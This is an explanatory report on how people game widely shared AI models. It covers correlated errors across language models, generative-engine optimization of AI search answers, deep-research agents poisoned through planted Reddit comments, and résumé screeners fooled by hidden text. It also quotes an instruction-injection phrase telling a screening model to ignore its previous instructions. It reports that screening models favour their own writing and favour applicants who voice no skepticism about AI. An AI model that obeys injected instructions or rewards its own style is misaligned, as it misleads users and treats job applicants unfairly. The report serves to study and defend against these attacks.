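# Gaming of widely used AI models, and whether it gets their weaknesses found and fixed

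## What a shared weakness is and how exploiting it could lead to its repair

Large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, now recommend products, answer questions that people used to type into a search engine, and help employers sort job applications. A handful of models do this work for millions of people. Anyone who learns what sways such a model can game it, which means changing what it reads to get an undeservedly good result. Website owners have gamed search engines for decades under the name of search-engine optimization (SEO), and search companies have kept adjusting their rankings in response. Something similar may happen with AI models, in which case the people who profit from a weakness would also help get it fixed.

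Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, posted an article on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) reprints his account, in which he adds that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not treat the claim as true.

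Germain's article worked because of a quirk, which is a systematic, repeatable tendency of a model to respond to something irrelevant to the merits of the case. Germain's ranking of himself was almost no evidence of how well he eats, yet it determined the answer. A shared quirk is one present in many deployments because they run the same model or models trained in similar ways. An exploiter is someone who shapes what a model reads to gain from a quirk. A gatekeeper is a system that ranks, selects or rejects people, products or pages, together with the organisation that runs it. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision. Google does both when it puts AI answers above its search results. But an employer may rent a résumé screener from a software firm that runs it on a model from OpenAI, and then it may not be obvious to any of the three companies who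 is responsible for a repair.

### One discovery, many deployments

Quirks that nobody would bother to look for in one company's in-house system become worth looking for in a widely used model, because a trick that exploits one can earn money in many deployments. Suppose a search costs *c* and has a chance *q* of finding a trick that earns *g* in each of the *N* deployments where it works. The search is worth making when *q* × *N* × *g* exceeds *c*. If the chance is one in ten and the trick earns $5 per deployment, the search justifies spending up to 50 cents when the trick works in one deployment and up to $5,000 when it works in ten thousand. This calculation ignores rivals, who copy the trick and reduce what each user earns from it.

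The damage grows with the same *N*, and so does the value of a repair, since a developer who removes a quirk from a model removes it from every product that runs the new version. Sharing a model also removes the chance of a second opinion. When employers judge independently, one employer's blind spot loses an applicant only one job. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed formally that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. This is because decision-makers who share a rule fail together.

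### Evidence that models share errors

All this matters more because rival companies' models often fail in the same ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among those options at random. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Pairs from the same company matched more often than other pairs, as did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for the company.

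The same researchers had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and rated 450 of the pairings by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may explain some of that, since one careless rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly drawn model, around 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably poor fits for the job. But because the models tend to judge alike, an applicant who found a quirk common to them could expect to pass most of the screenings.

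Measurements on this year's models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, on judging which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The sample was small, at 400 comparisons with roughly thirty errors per model, and the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68.

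Adding more models to a vote is therefore a poor defence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on questions of Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Discarding hesitant answers would not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which covers a much smaller set of questions, reports that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option with high confidence in 10 of the 15 cases that both missed.

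Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is more than one should expect. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed leaderboard data of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers), with an extra allowance for how hard each question is. Models can miss the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. With that allowance, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some turned slightly negative. But a second experiment showed that the allowance can also hide similarity. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer looked alike, because a question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation came back once they added other companies' models. They also prove that a rich enough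 baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by a group of smaller models, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This does less to rule out difficulty as the cause than it might, because the two groups' errors barely correlate, so the questions small models get wrong are a poor guide to what is hard for large ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for wrong options that most models choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 between the models whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 between the least alike. Variety therefore reduces shared failures, but the available models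 are not varied enough to make their failures independent.

The argument about baselines doesn't matter to an exploiter, because two models that fail together on a question because it is hard still fail together. The larger gap in the evidence is that it covers wrong answers to exam questions, while an exploiter needs a change to the input that moves several models the same way. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It covers rewriting strategies meant to make political parties more visible in AI answers about elections, across several AI systems and measures of visibility. Changes to a text's structure produced significant gains in all nine combinations of system and measure, changes to its argumentation in seven, and changes to its style in only two. So some tricks transfer well between systems and others hardly at all. It seems reasonable to expect that a trick found on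 one leading model will often work on its rivals, but Claude's resistance to the hot-dog article shows that it won't always.

### Five steps from quirk to correction

For exploitation to end in a repair, five things have to happen in order, and each can fail.

1. The quirk exists, and someone can gain by it. Many faults drop out here. A model that gives bad advice about a rare disease does harm, but there may be nobody who earns anything by setting the fault off.
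2. Someone searches for it. People search where they expect to be paid for it, so a quirk that is worth little to each user, or that takes thousands of queries to detect, can lie undisturbed for years.
3. Someone exploits it. The finder may fear the law, lack the means, or use the trick so sparingly that it leaves no trace.
4. The responsible party notices. This is harder than it sounds, because successful gaming looks like ordinary success: the page ranks well, the applicant gets the interview. A gatekeeper that never learns how its choices turned out has little to go on. And a deployer that does notice may never tell the developer.
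5. The responsible party repairs it. The company may judge that a repair costs more than the harm, much of which falls on other people. Or it may block one version of the trick and leave the quirk in the model.

Because steps two to five must all succeed, their chances multiply. If each succeeded 70% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 24% of the quirks that someone could gain from exploiting would be repaired this way. This is a reason to distrust any argument that goes straight from "people are exploiting this" to "so it will get fixed".

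### Found, known and removed

Exploiters may find a weakness in a model before its developers do, and the developers may leave it in place even after they learn of it. In the hot-dog case, both groups knew of the weakness before Germain wrote anything, and he could still exploit it. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he got the idea from Lily Ray, an SEO expert, who told him that the problem was already widespread. When he contacted the companies, they said they knew about it and were working on it.

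Ordinary software, where people have reported flaws to makers for decades, has better records of how long it takes to fix a known flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, puts the Google Chrome browser team's median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders at 44 days in 2025. But most of the flaws reported to software makers in bulk remain unfixed, and a company that keeps up with a few reports at a time can fall behind when many arrive at once.

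Makers of AI products are often not set up to receive reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which are their published rules for outsiders who want to report a weakness. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed AI weaknesses, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection (text placed in a model's input to steer its output) and 17% accepted reports of hallucination (invented facts). A report that a chatbot repeats made-up rankings could count as either. Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier case where researchers told the makers of commercial language systems that imperceptible changes to a text's encoding could mislead their models. Most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

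### Exploiting, demonstrating and testing

People who exploit a weakness want it to last, so they have little reason to report it. Those responsible for fixing it therefore learn of it mainly from the effects of exploitation, such as odd rankings, complaints or bad hires, after someone has already been harmed.

Germain, by contrast, demonstrated a weakness in public. He chose hot dogs because a silly subject would draw attention to the problem, and because he thought calling himself the best tech reporter might be unethical. Such a demonstration does little direct harm and reaches the people who could fix the weakness, but it also shows everyone else how to exploit it. A Business Insider reporter soon tried to take his hot-dog title by the same method, without success, and less playful imitators do not publicize their attempts.

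In commissioned testing, a developer or deployer pays people to attack its own system and report to it privately. If done carefully, this harms no one. But the testers test what their contract covers, and the company can withhold or ignore what they find. Bug bounties are standing offers of money for reported weaknesses. Anyone can join the search, and the reward competes with what a finder could earn by exploiting the weakness. Piao and colleagues review research on ordinary software, which found that bounties bring in more reports, often at lower cost than a firm's own security work.

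### Two rival claims

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) makes the most careful case that exploitation speeds correction. In its model, a decision-maker scores people by a weighted sum of their features and publishes the weights. Each person who arrives has a limited budget and spends it all on the feature *k* that will raise their score the most, which is the one with the largest ratio of weight to cost, |β̂(*k*)| / *c*(*k*). The decision-maker then sees the person's actual outcome and periodically refits the weights to all the results so far. If a heavily weighted feature has no true effect, people work on changing it, their outcomes do not improve, and its weight falls at the next refit. People then switch to another feature. The weights approach the true effects, given enough people and an assumption about how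 the decision-maker breaks ties between equally good fits.

In their example, a university finds in its old records that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If its formula favored applicants whose parents had expensive cars, applicants would rent them, the link between cars and success would weaken, and the university would correct the formula.

The result depends on the decision-maker seeing true outcomes and refitting, which a chatbot that recommends accounting software may never do. It also depends on people really changing the feature, and Bechavod and colleagues say explicitly that deceit would not help. Like a rented car, a forged transcript raises an applicant's score without improving performance, so a university that received many forgeries would learn to discount grades as well as cars. Germain's article was a forgery in this sense, so the theorem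 gives only limited support to hopes about gaming of that kind.

The opposing view is that exploitation only adds harm, because testers, demonstrators or the company's own staff would have found the quirk anyway, perhaps a little later and without victims. Defending against gaming also has drawbacks. Work that Bechavod and colleagues cite found that a classifier built to resist manipulation can force even qualified people to spend effort manipulating their features to pass.

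Deciding between these views requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without exploiters, so it isn't enough to point to a weakness that people exploited and a company then fixed. If a developer's own testers would have caught the quirk a month later, the benefit of repairing it a month earlier has to outweigh the damage the exploiters did. If nobody else would ever have looked for it, the exploiters can claim much more credit. Some of the harm would have occurred without them, because a quirk distorts decisions even when no one is trying to use it.

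Even in a well-documented case, it is hard to know when a weakness would otherwise have been repaired. After the hot-dog story, Google extended the wording of its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. But eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports Google's position that the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. The change may have been a response to the exploiters, to Germain, or to neither.

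## How AI search answers are manipulated

AI search products build an answer in stages, and people who write web pages can influence most of those stages. The system first decides whether to search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. If it searches, it turns the user's question into one or more queries, retrieves pages, ranks them, and picks passages to give the model, which can take in only a limited amount of text. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the system cites some of the pages.

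Exploiters can rarely affect whether an AI system searches the web. But they can use ordinary search-engine optimization (SEO) to get a page retrieved, or add a comment to a page that search engines already rank highly. They can also word the text so that the system selects it and the model repeats it. Changing online content so that AI systems cite, mention or recommend it is called generative-engine optimization (GEO).

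Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that an answer cites a given page into three factors:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

In one audit that the survey covers, ChatGPT did no web search in 57.8% of runs. Suppose it retrieves a certain page in a tenth of the other runs and cites it in a quarter of those. The page is then cited in about 1% of all answers. A rewrite that makes ChatGPT twice as likely to cite the page after retrieving it raises this to about 2%. Most GEO research has worked only on making retrieved pages more likely to be cited.

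### An article with no rivals

Thomas Germain's hot-dog experiment of February 2026 shows how easy it is to manipulate AI search answers when nobody else has written about a subject. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain says the work took him 20 minutes. His article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular in his profession and cited a recent contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American that his site doesn't get much traffic, but it didn't need much because hardly anyone looks the subject up. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's record of searches for it as a flat line. A system that searched for the best hot-dog eaters among tech journalists would find little besides his page, and no competing account.

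Unlike ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, Claude did not accept the ranking, but one hoax tests only one kind of claim, so the result does not show that Claude is hard to manipulate in general. The experiment is also weak evidence about subjects like antivirus software, where many companies compete for the same recommendation.

### The first GEO study and what later tests found

Aggarwal and colleagues named GEO in a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024. As Martinez describes it, they took 10,000 queries and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured what share of the answer's words the model attributed to it, giving more weight to words near the start. The average share was 19.3% before rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing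 the page with keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

Marketers turned this into a promise that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%. Martinez objects that the page was already among the five the model had to read, so the figure doesn't measure whether a search would find the page or whether anyone would click on it. The five shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. Adding citations to sources raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115% and lowered the first-ranked page's by 30%.

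The standard tips did badly in later tests. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, tested them across six subject areas and two tasks. According to Martinez, only three of 54 combinations of tip and subject area produced a significant gain, and none did when the task was answering questions. Gains also shrank as more competitors used the same tips. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test environment with 171,003 documents, included the retrieval stage that Aggarwal and colleagues had left out. In its tests, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited. A rewrite can therefore help once the model is reading the page but still do harm overall, because the page turns up in fewer searches.

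In an experiment with 252,000 trials on six models, a passage's relevance to the question and its position in the list had the largest and most reliable effects on which source a model cited first. Relevance is a proper reason to cite a page, but position isn't, at least when the order doesn't reflect quality.

Martinez also doubts that GEO has much effect on business. In one study, visits from ChatGPT to a website's treated pages grew 5.7-fold, but those to its untreated pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. A controlled analysis put GEO's own effect at 1.82-fold, and a placebo check left open whether even that was real. None of the 45 studies shows a lasting effect across several platforms on whether AI systems find a page or on what users do afterwards. GEO sellers therefore have much less evidence that it pays than their clients may suppose, though this doesn't mean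 it never works.

### One rewriting strategy, five models

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether one way of rewriting product descriptions works on models from different companies. They collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had language models reword them, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. Their five "engines" were language models instructed to rank the ten listings, not live shopping services. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 2,000 tests, they rewrote one randomly chosen listing and recorded how many places it moved.

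The researchers began with fifteen common ideas about how to get models to rank a listing higher, and most of these backfired. Rewriting a listing as an advertisement lowered it by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, depending on the model. An authoritative tone lowered the average rank on all five models. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise each of the fifteen instructions, using the results from four of the models. The revised instructions converged on clear structure, concrete attributes, words that buyers would probably use, and no invented facts.

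The revision process didn't use GPT-5 or Claude, so results on those models show whether the strategy transfers. All fifteen revised instructions did better than their originals on GPT-5, and thirteen did on Claude. But much of this improvement only made up for the harm the original instructions had done to listings' ranks. On GPT-5, only four of the fifteen revised instructions improved a listing's rank compared with leaving it alone, and the best gained about a tenth of a place. On Llama, fourteen improved it. A seller would have done better with a stronger writer, since descriptions written by GPT-5 from a one-sentence request to optimize them gained 0.56 places on average and improved on every model. What transferred was mostly competent product writing rather than a way to exploit a shared quirk, because a description that makes a product's real features easier to compare gives the model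 better grounds for ranking it.

### How far hostile methods go

Exploiters can achieve much larger effects when they can keep testing their text against the model they want to influence. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a method that adds text to a product's entry and revises it according to the resulting ranking. The paper tests CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, using products from 15 Amazon categories. With the best kind of text for each case, the target product ranked first 80.3% of the time and in the top three 86.6% of the time.

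These numbers depend heavily on the setup. The target product was always last in a fixed list of ten, and without manipulation the models tended to keep the list in the order they received it. Martinez adds that CORE supplies the list directly, so a product doesn't have to be found first, and that CORE can produce fabricated reviews. CORE is evidence that a model's ranking is easy to change for an exploiter who controls a listing and can query the model freely.

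Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, put 15 methods through one common test, with 729 target items and ten random orderings of each list. (Aggarwal and colleagues' set of queries has nearly the same name but is unrelated.) They scored each method by the share of the possible climb that it achieved:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A score of 1 means that the item went from last to first. The strongest method had a language model propose additions to a description, tested each one on the ranking model, and refined those that did best. It scored 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items into first place. A general rewrite by a model without access to the ranking system scored 0.125. Strings of text computed from the ranking model's weights scored at most 0.031, because they worked poorly when the ranking instruction differed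 from the one used to compute them. An exploiter therefore gains more from testing changes on the product, which anyone can do if it is public, than from knowing how the model works inside.

The same methods tended to do well on all four language models tested. Any two models' rankings of the methods correlated at between 0.84 and 0.94. The size of the gains varied, with the main rewriting method gaining more than three times as much on Mistral 7B as on GPT-4o-mini. The tested models are small or older, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading models.

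Nimase and colleagues also found a reason to distrust headline figures. When they scored texts produced by an earlier method, the average gain was 0.25 with that method's own evaluation program but 0.05 with theirs. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores are also hard to compare because some tests let a method add one short sequence and others let it rewrite a whole page. A higher score may therefore reflect more freedom to edit rather than a better method.

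### Planting a sentence where agents already look

All these studies assume that the system has already found the exploiter's text. Deep-research agents split a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations, so one page is a small part of what they read. This protects them less than it might seem to, because Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches often return the same few pages. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages that the public can write on, mostly on Reddit, made up 17–23% of the results. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

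Someone who comments on such a page can therefore influence answers to many questions without knowing how users will phrase them. To test this without putting false claims on the web, the researchers intercepted search results before they reached the agent. They took the short extract from the page that the agent retrieved most often for that topic and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business.

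| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the altered page | Reports naming the invented entity, when it did | Share of all reports naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of all reports, but its detailed results show that this range applies only to runs in which the altered page turned up. The attack still worked when the planted text was diluted. When the researchers put a longer passage at the end of complete Reddit threads, where it was under 4% of everything retrieved, the agents named the invented entity in 30–53% of the runs that included the passage.

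Press accounts differ on which systems the researchers attacked. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* says the targets were the agents that power tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* correctly reports that the researchers ran the full attack only on the three open-source agents, using GPT-4o-mini. For the commercial products, they only counted citations, because a real attack would have meant publishing false text. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited pages open to public contributions in 623 of 5,157 citations, or 12%. OpenAI's Deep Research cited such pages in three of 748. OpenAI's product looks much less exposed to text planted on these pages, unless it reads many of them without citing them.

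The subject also made a large difference. When agents retrieved the altered page, 45–100% of their reports mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent, while 0–30% mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more skeptical of unknown currencies. For weight-loss supplements, the altered page never reached the agents because they kept retrieving other kinds of sources. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. However, those questions came from Reddit posts and may be unusually likely to lead a search back to Reddit.

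It is uncertain whether a planted comment would last long enough to matter, because the researchers did not test how many such comments moderators would remove or how long the same pages keep appearing in searches.

### Why some texts work

The most effective short texts answer the question in nearly the user's own words. Harold Triedman, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that a snippet very similar to the query can be particularly convincing to a model. Earlier work by Wan and colleagues, which Martinez reviews, found that when sources disagreed, models favored text that addressed the question directly and often gave less weight to signs of credibility such as scientific references. This preference is a quirk because a sentence can closely match a question and still be false.

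Concrete details such as prices, dates, figures and definitions help because they are easy to extract from a page and attribute to it. Readers would want these details if they were true, but invented ones are just as easy to extract. Accounts of personal experience can work similarly. One version of CORE writes them as if a customer had bought the product and compared it with others. Jin and colleagues found that these accounts worked better on Gemini and Grok than a step-by-step argument for the product, while the argument worked better on GPT-4o and Claude.

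Some exploiters hide instructions to the model in a web page instead of relying on persuasion. This is called instruction injection, a form of prompt injection. According to Martinez, it moved products up about three places in a 2024 test on a Perplexity model. In another study, attacks of this general kind raised the rate at which an AI system recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59.4%. Both experiments showed that commercial systems were vulnerable at the time, but the companies have since changed their products.

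### Where helpful rewriting ends

The same kind of edit can help readers or deceive them, depending on whether what it adds is true. Martinez proposes four tests for legitimate optimization: the facts and qualifications stay true, the evidence is real, the page contains no hidden instructions to the model, and the author discloses any commercial interest and treats competitors fairly. A seller who adds the correct dimensions of a toaster passes all four. Germain's article fails because the contest never happened. The hardest cases involve disclosure. A restaurant owner who poses as a customer on Reddit to recommend the restaurant may describe good food truthfully, but still misleads readers about who is recommending it.

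Bagga and colleagues argue that a simple defense can push people who game rankings toward honest descriptions. They told the ranking models to mark down manipulative descriptions and list the ones that looked questionable. At first, the models flagged every listing rewritten under instructions to use extreme superlatives, and these listings fell more than four places on GPT-5. The researchers then had a language model revise the instructions so that listings would gain rank without being flagged. The revised instructions called for neutral, factual prose. The models flagged under 8% of the resulting rewrites, which gained about half a place on GPT-5.

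If this held generally, GEO would need little repair, because competition for rank would make listings more useful. The experiment is good evidence that crude exaggeration doesn't help against a model that has been warned about it. It is weaker evidence about subtle deceit, because the revision process rewarded avoiding flags, which a well-disguised falsehood also does. Volunteers checked 100 rewrites against the original listings and scored them 91 out of 100 for faithfulness, but those rewrites came from the ordinary optimized instructions, not the attacks.

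Nimase and colleagues' results for filters are less encouraging. They had a language model judge whether descriptions contained content meant to influence a ranking system. At the threshold they used, it wrongly flagged 6% of untouched descriptions. It caught about three quarters of the rewrites that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that adopted an authoritative tone. A second filter, which looked for promotional words, did well on some of the rewrites that the judge missed and poorly on others. Together, the two filters flagged 10% of untouched descriptions, and the best attack still kept nearly half its gain. Stricter thresholds would catch more rewrites but also reject more honest sellers.

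Planted comments are even harder to catch because there is so little to judge. Zhang and colleagues tried a standard filter that treats clumsy or unpredictable text as suspicious, but the planted text looked less suspicious than real Reddit comments because it was more fluent. Comparing finished reports did not help either, since a manipulated report looked much like a clean one on the same question. Blocking Reddit, Wikipedia and six similar sites did stop the attack. The researchers say that blocking degrades the reports. Measured quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, but they say this measure mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of firsthand experience. Until someone measures that loss with real users, it is hard to say whether blocking would do more harm than good, especially for questions about health or money.

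### How platforms responded

Volunteer moderators on Reddit were among the first to act. Zhang and colleagues say that after a draft of their paper became public, several communities reported attempts to manipulate AI answers and changed their moderation. But 404 Media had covered one such case, a ban on discussing peptides in the forum r/biohackers, a week before it covered the study. The moderators banned the topic because promoters had posted so much inauthentic content about it. The promoters seem to have exposed themselves by posting so much. The ban took away their access to the forum, but it also stopped honest users from discussing peptides there and did not change the AI systems.

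Google can act on its search results as well as its models. It introduced the new wording on AI answers in its spam policy on 15 May 2026, and from 24 to 26 June it rolled out a spam update, which changed the automated systems that enforce the policy. Demoting a page in Google's results can also protect other AI tools that use those results. The three open-source agents in the Cornell Tech study, for instance, got their pages from Google through a paid service. Demotion is a reasonable remedy for a page like Germain's, which exists only to make a false claim. It suits planted comments less well, because demoting a Reddit thread for one dishonest sentence also makes honest users' comments in it harder to find.

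404 Media reports that a German court has ruled that Google can be held liable for the content of its AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. This liability makes false answers costly for Google, which gives it another reason to correct them, even when the people misled are not in a position to complain.

Telling whether manipulation fell after Google's measures would take a careful study, because the sources cited in AI answers change constantly. Martinez covers a 45-day audit of four engines in which the overlap between sources cited on different days was only about 0.34–0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar figures. A manipulated page can therefore drop out of an answer by chance and return the next day, so researchers would have to ask the same questions many times both before and after the measures. They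 would also need to track engines that the measures didn't apply to, since exploiters might have changed their methods over the same weeks for unrelated reasons.

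## How job applicants game résumé screeners

A résumé screener has to read whatever file an applicant sends, whereas an AI search system may never retrieve an exploiter's page. But applicants can seldom test a résumé on the employer's system before applying, and they don't know which model it uses unless a disclosure rule requires the employer to tell them. So they mostly rely on tricks that other people claim have worked.

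### From file to score

In a typical screener, a program called a parser first extracts the text from the file, usually a PDF. Other software sorts the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and often compares these with the job's requirements. A language model then scores or ranks the applicants, and a recruiter looks at those near the top.

A PDF stores text as characters plus instructions for drawing them, such as their size, color and position. The parser needs only the characters, so the model also receives words that are white on a white page, in 1-point type, or outside the edge of the page. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a message to ChatGPT at the bottom of a résumé only because he had turned all the text black. Another applicant hid more than 120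 lines of code in the file data of a headshot.

### Keywords, hidden data, instructions and open rewriting

Applicants gamed keyword searches long before employers used language models. They repeated terms from the job advertisement so that a program counting matches would rank them higher. If the terms are visible and the applicant has the skills, this is hard to distinguish from sensible tailoring. Others hid the terms in white text. According to Fortune (2024), Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, chief innovation officer of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, said that this works but might account for only 10–15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés.

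Data injection means adding professional content that only a machine will read. The simplest form is hidden keywords, but applicants may also add an invented job, a degree, or the advertisement's requirements copied word for word. The added text looks like more evidence that the applicant is qualified, so it can affect a keyword filter as well as a language model.

Applicants also use instruction injection, for example by hiding a sentence that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and call the candidate exceptional. This works only if the sentence survives parsing and the model treats it as an order. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) stopped every attack in a synthetic test by marking off résumé text as data, but not every employer's system does this. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that sorted LinkedIn profiles into non-matches,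 potential matches and strong matches for a job. Some types of injection moved a profile into a higher class more than 80% of the time.

In open rewriting, the applicant asks a chatbot to improve the résumé and sends the result, without hiding anything in it. In a survey of 1,200 US job seekers by the hiring platform Greenhouse, three in four said they used AI to polish their applications (Paoli, 2025, *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*). Most of this is ordinary editing. It exploits a quirk in the screener only if the screener scores the chatbot's style higher than any real improvement in clarity justifies.

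### When the same model writes and screens

Models seem to reward their own style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They had several models write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for measurable differences in the writing, they found that the five most biased models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. At 82 points, GPT-4o would choose its own about 91% of the time.

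The adjustment could have missed real differences in quality, so the researchers also had people judge a sample of the pairs. The three models checked this way consistently chose their own summaries even where people preferred the human-written version. In simulated hiring rounds with four interview places, résumés with summaries written by the screening model were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

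Whether the applicant uses the same chatbot as the employer matters much less. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's over its own. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant self-preference between models when they used human judgments as the standard of quality. An applicant who doesn't know which model the employer runs can therefore expect much of the benefit from any good chatbot. The main pairwise test showed the models only the two summaries, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it would be for a complete résumé.

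The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Telling GPT-4o not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut its preference from 82 to 61 points. Letting two small models vote alongside it cut the preference to 30. But replacing the small models' votes with coin tosses would have cut it to 41, since GPT-4o would decide the outcome only when the two tosses differed. Much of the improvement could therefore come from adding noise, which would also make the screener worse at recognizing a good résumé.

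Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of those models acted as screeners, scoring the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored highest, at 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, that advantage shrank to 0.12 points. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference.

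Some people still lose a place because of these differences. In the worst pairing, all 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small free model, Llama-3.1-8B, and all 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in the scores displaced about two of 25 even when everyone used the same model. Real applicants would rarely divide this way, so the usual effect should be smaller.

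Similarity in meaning to the job advertisement raised a letter's score far more than any other feature, with readability second. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model wrote the letter. Screeners thus favor text that resembles the advertisement, much as AI search systems favor text that resembles the question. A chatbot given the advertisement will produce such text even if the applicant doesn't intend to game anything.

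Applicants can also exploit a screener's preferences by leaving out opinions it disfavors. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared versions of the same résumé and found that models tended to prefer those that did not express skepticism about AI, even though the skeptical version was professional and constructive. A candidate who deletes a skeptical sentence gains an undeserved advantage, and no detector could find anything wrong with the file.

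### Hidden text in 196,682 real résumés

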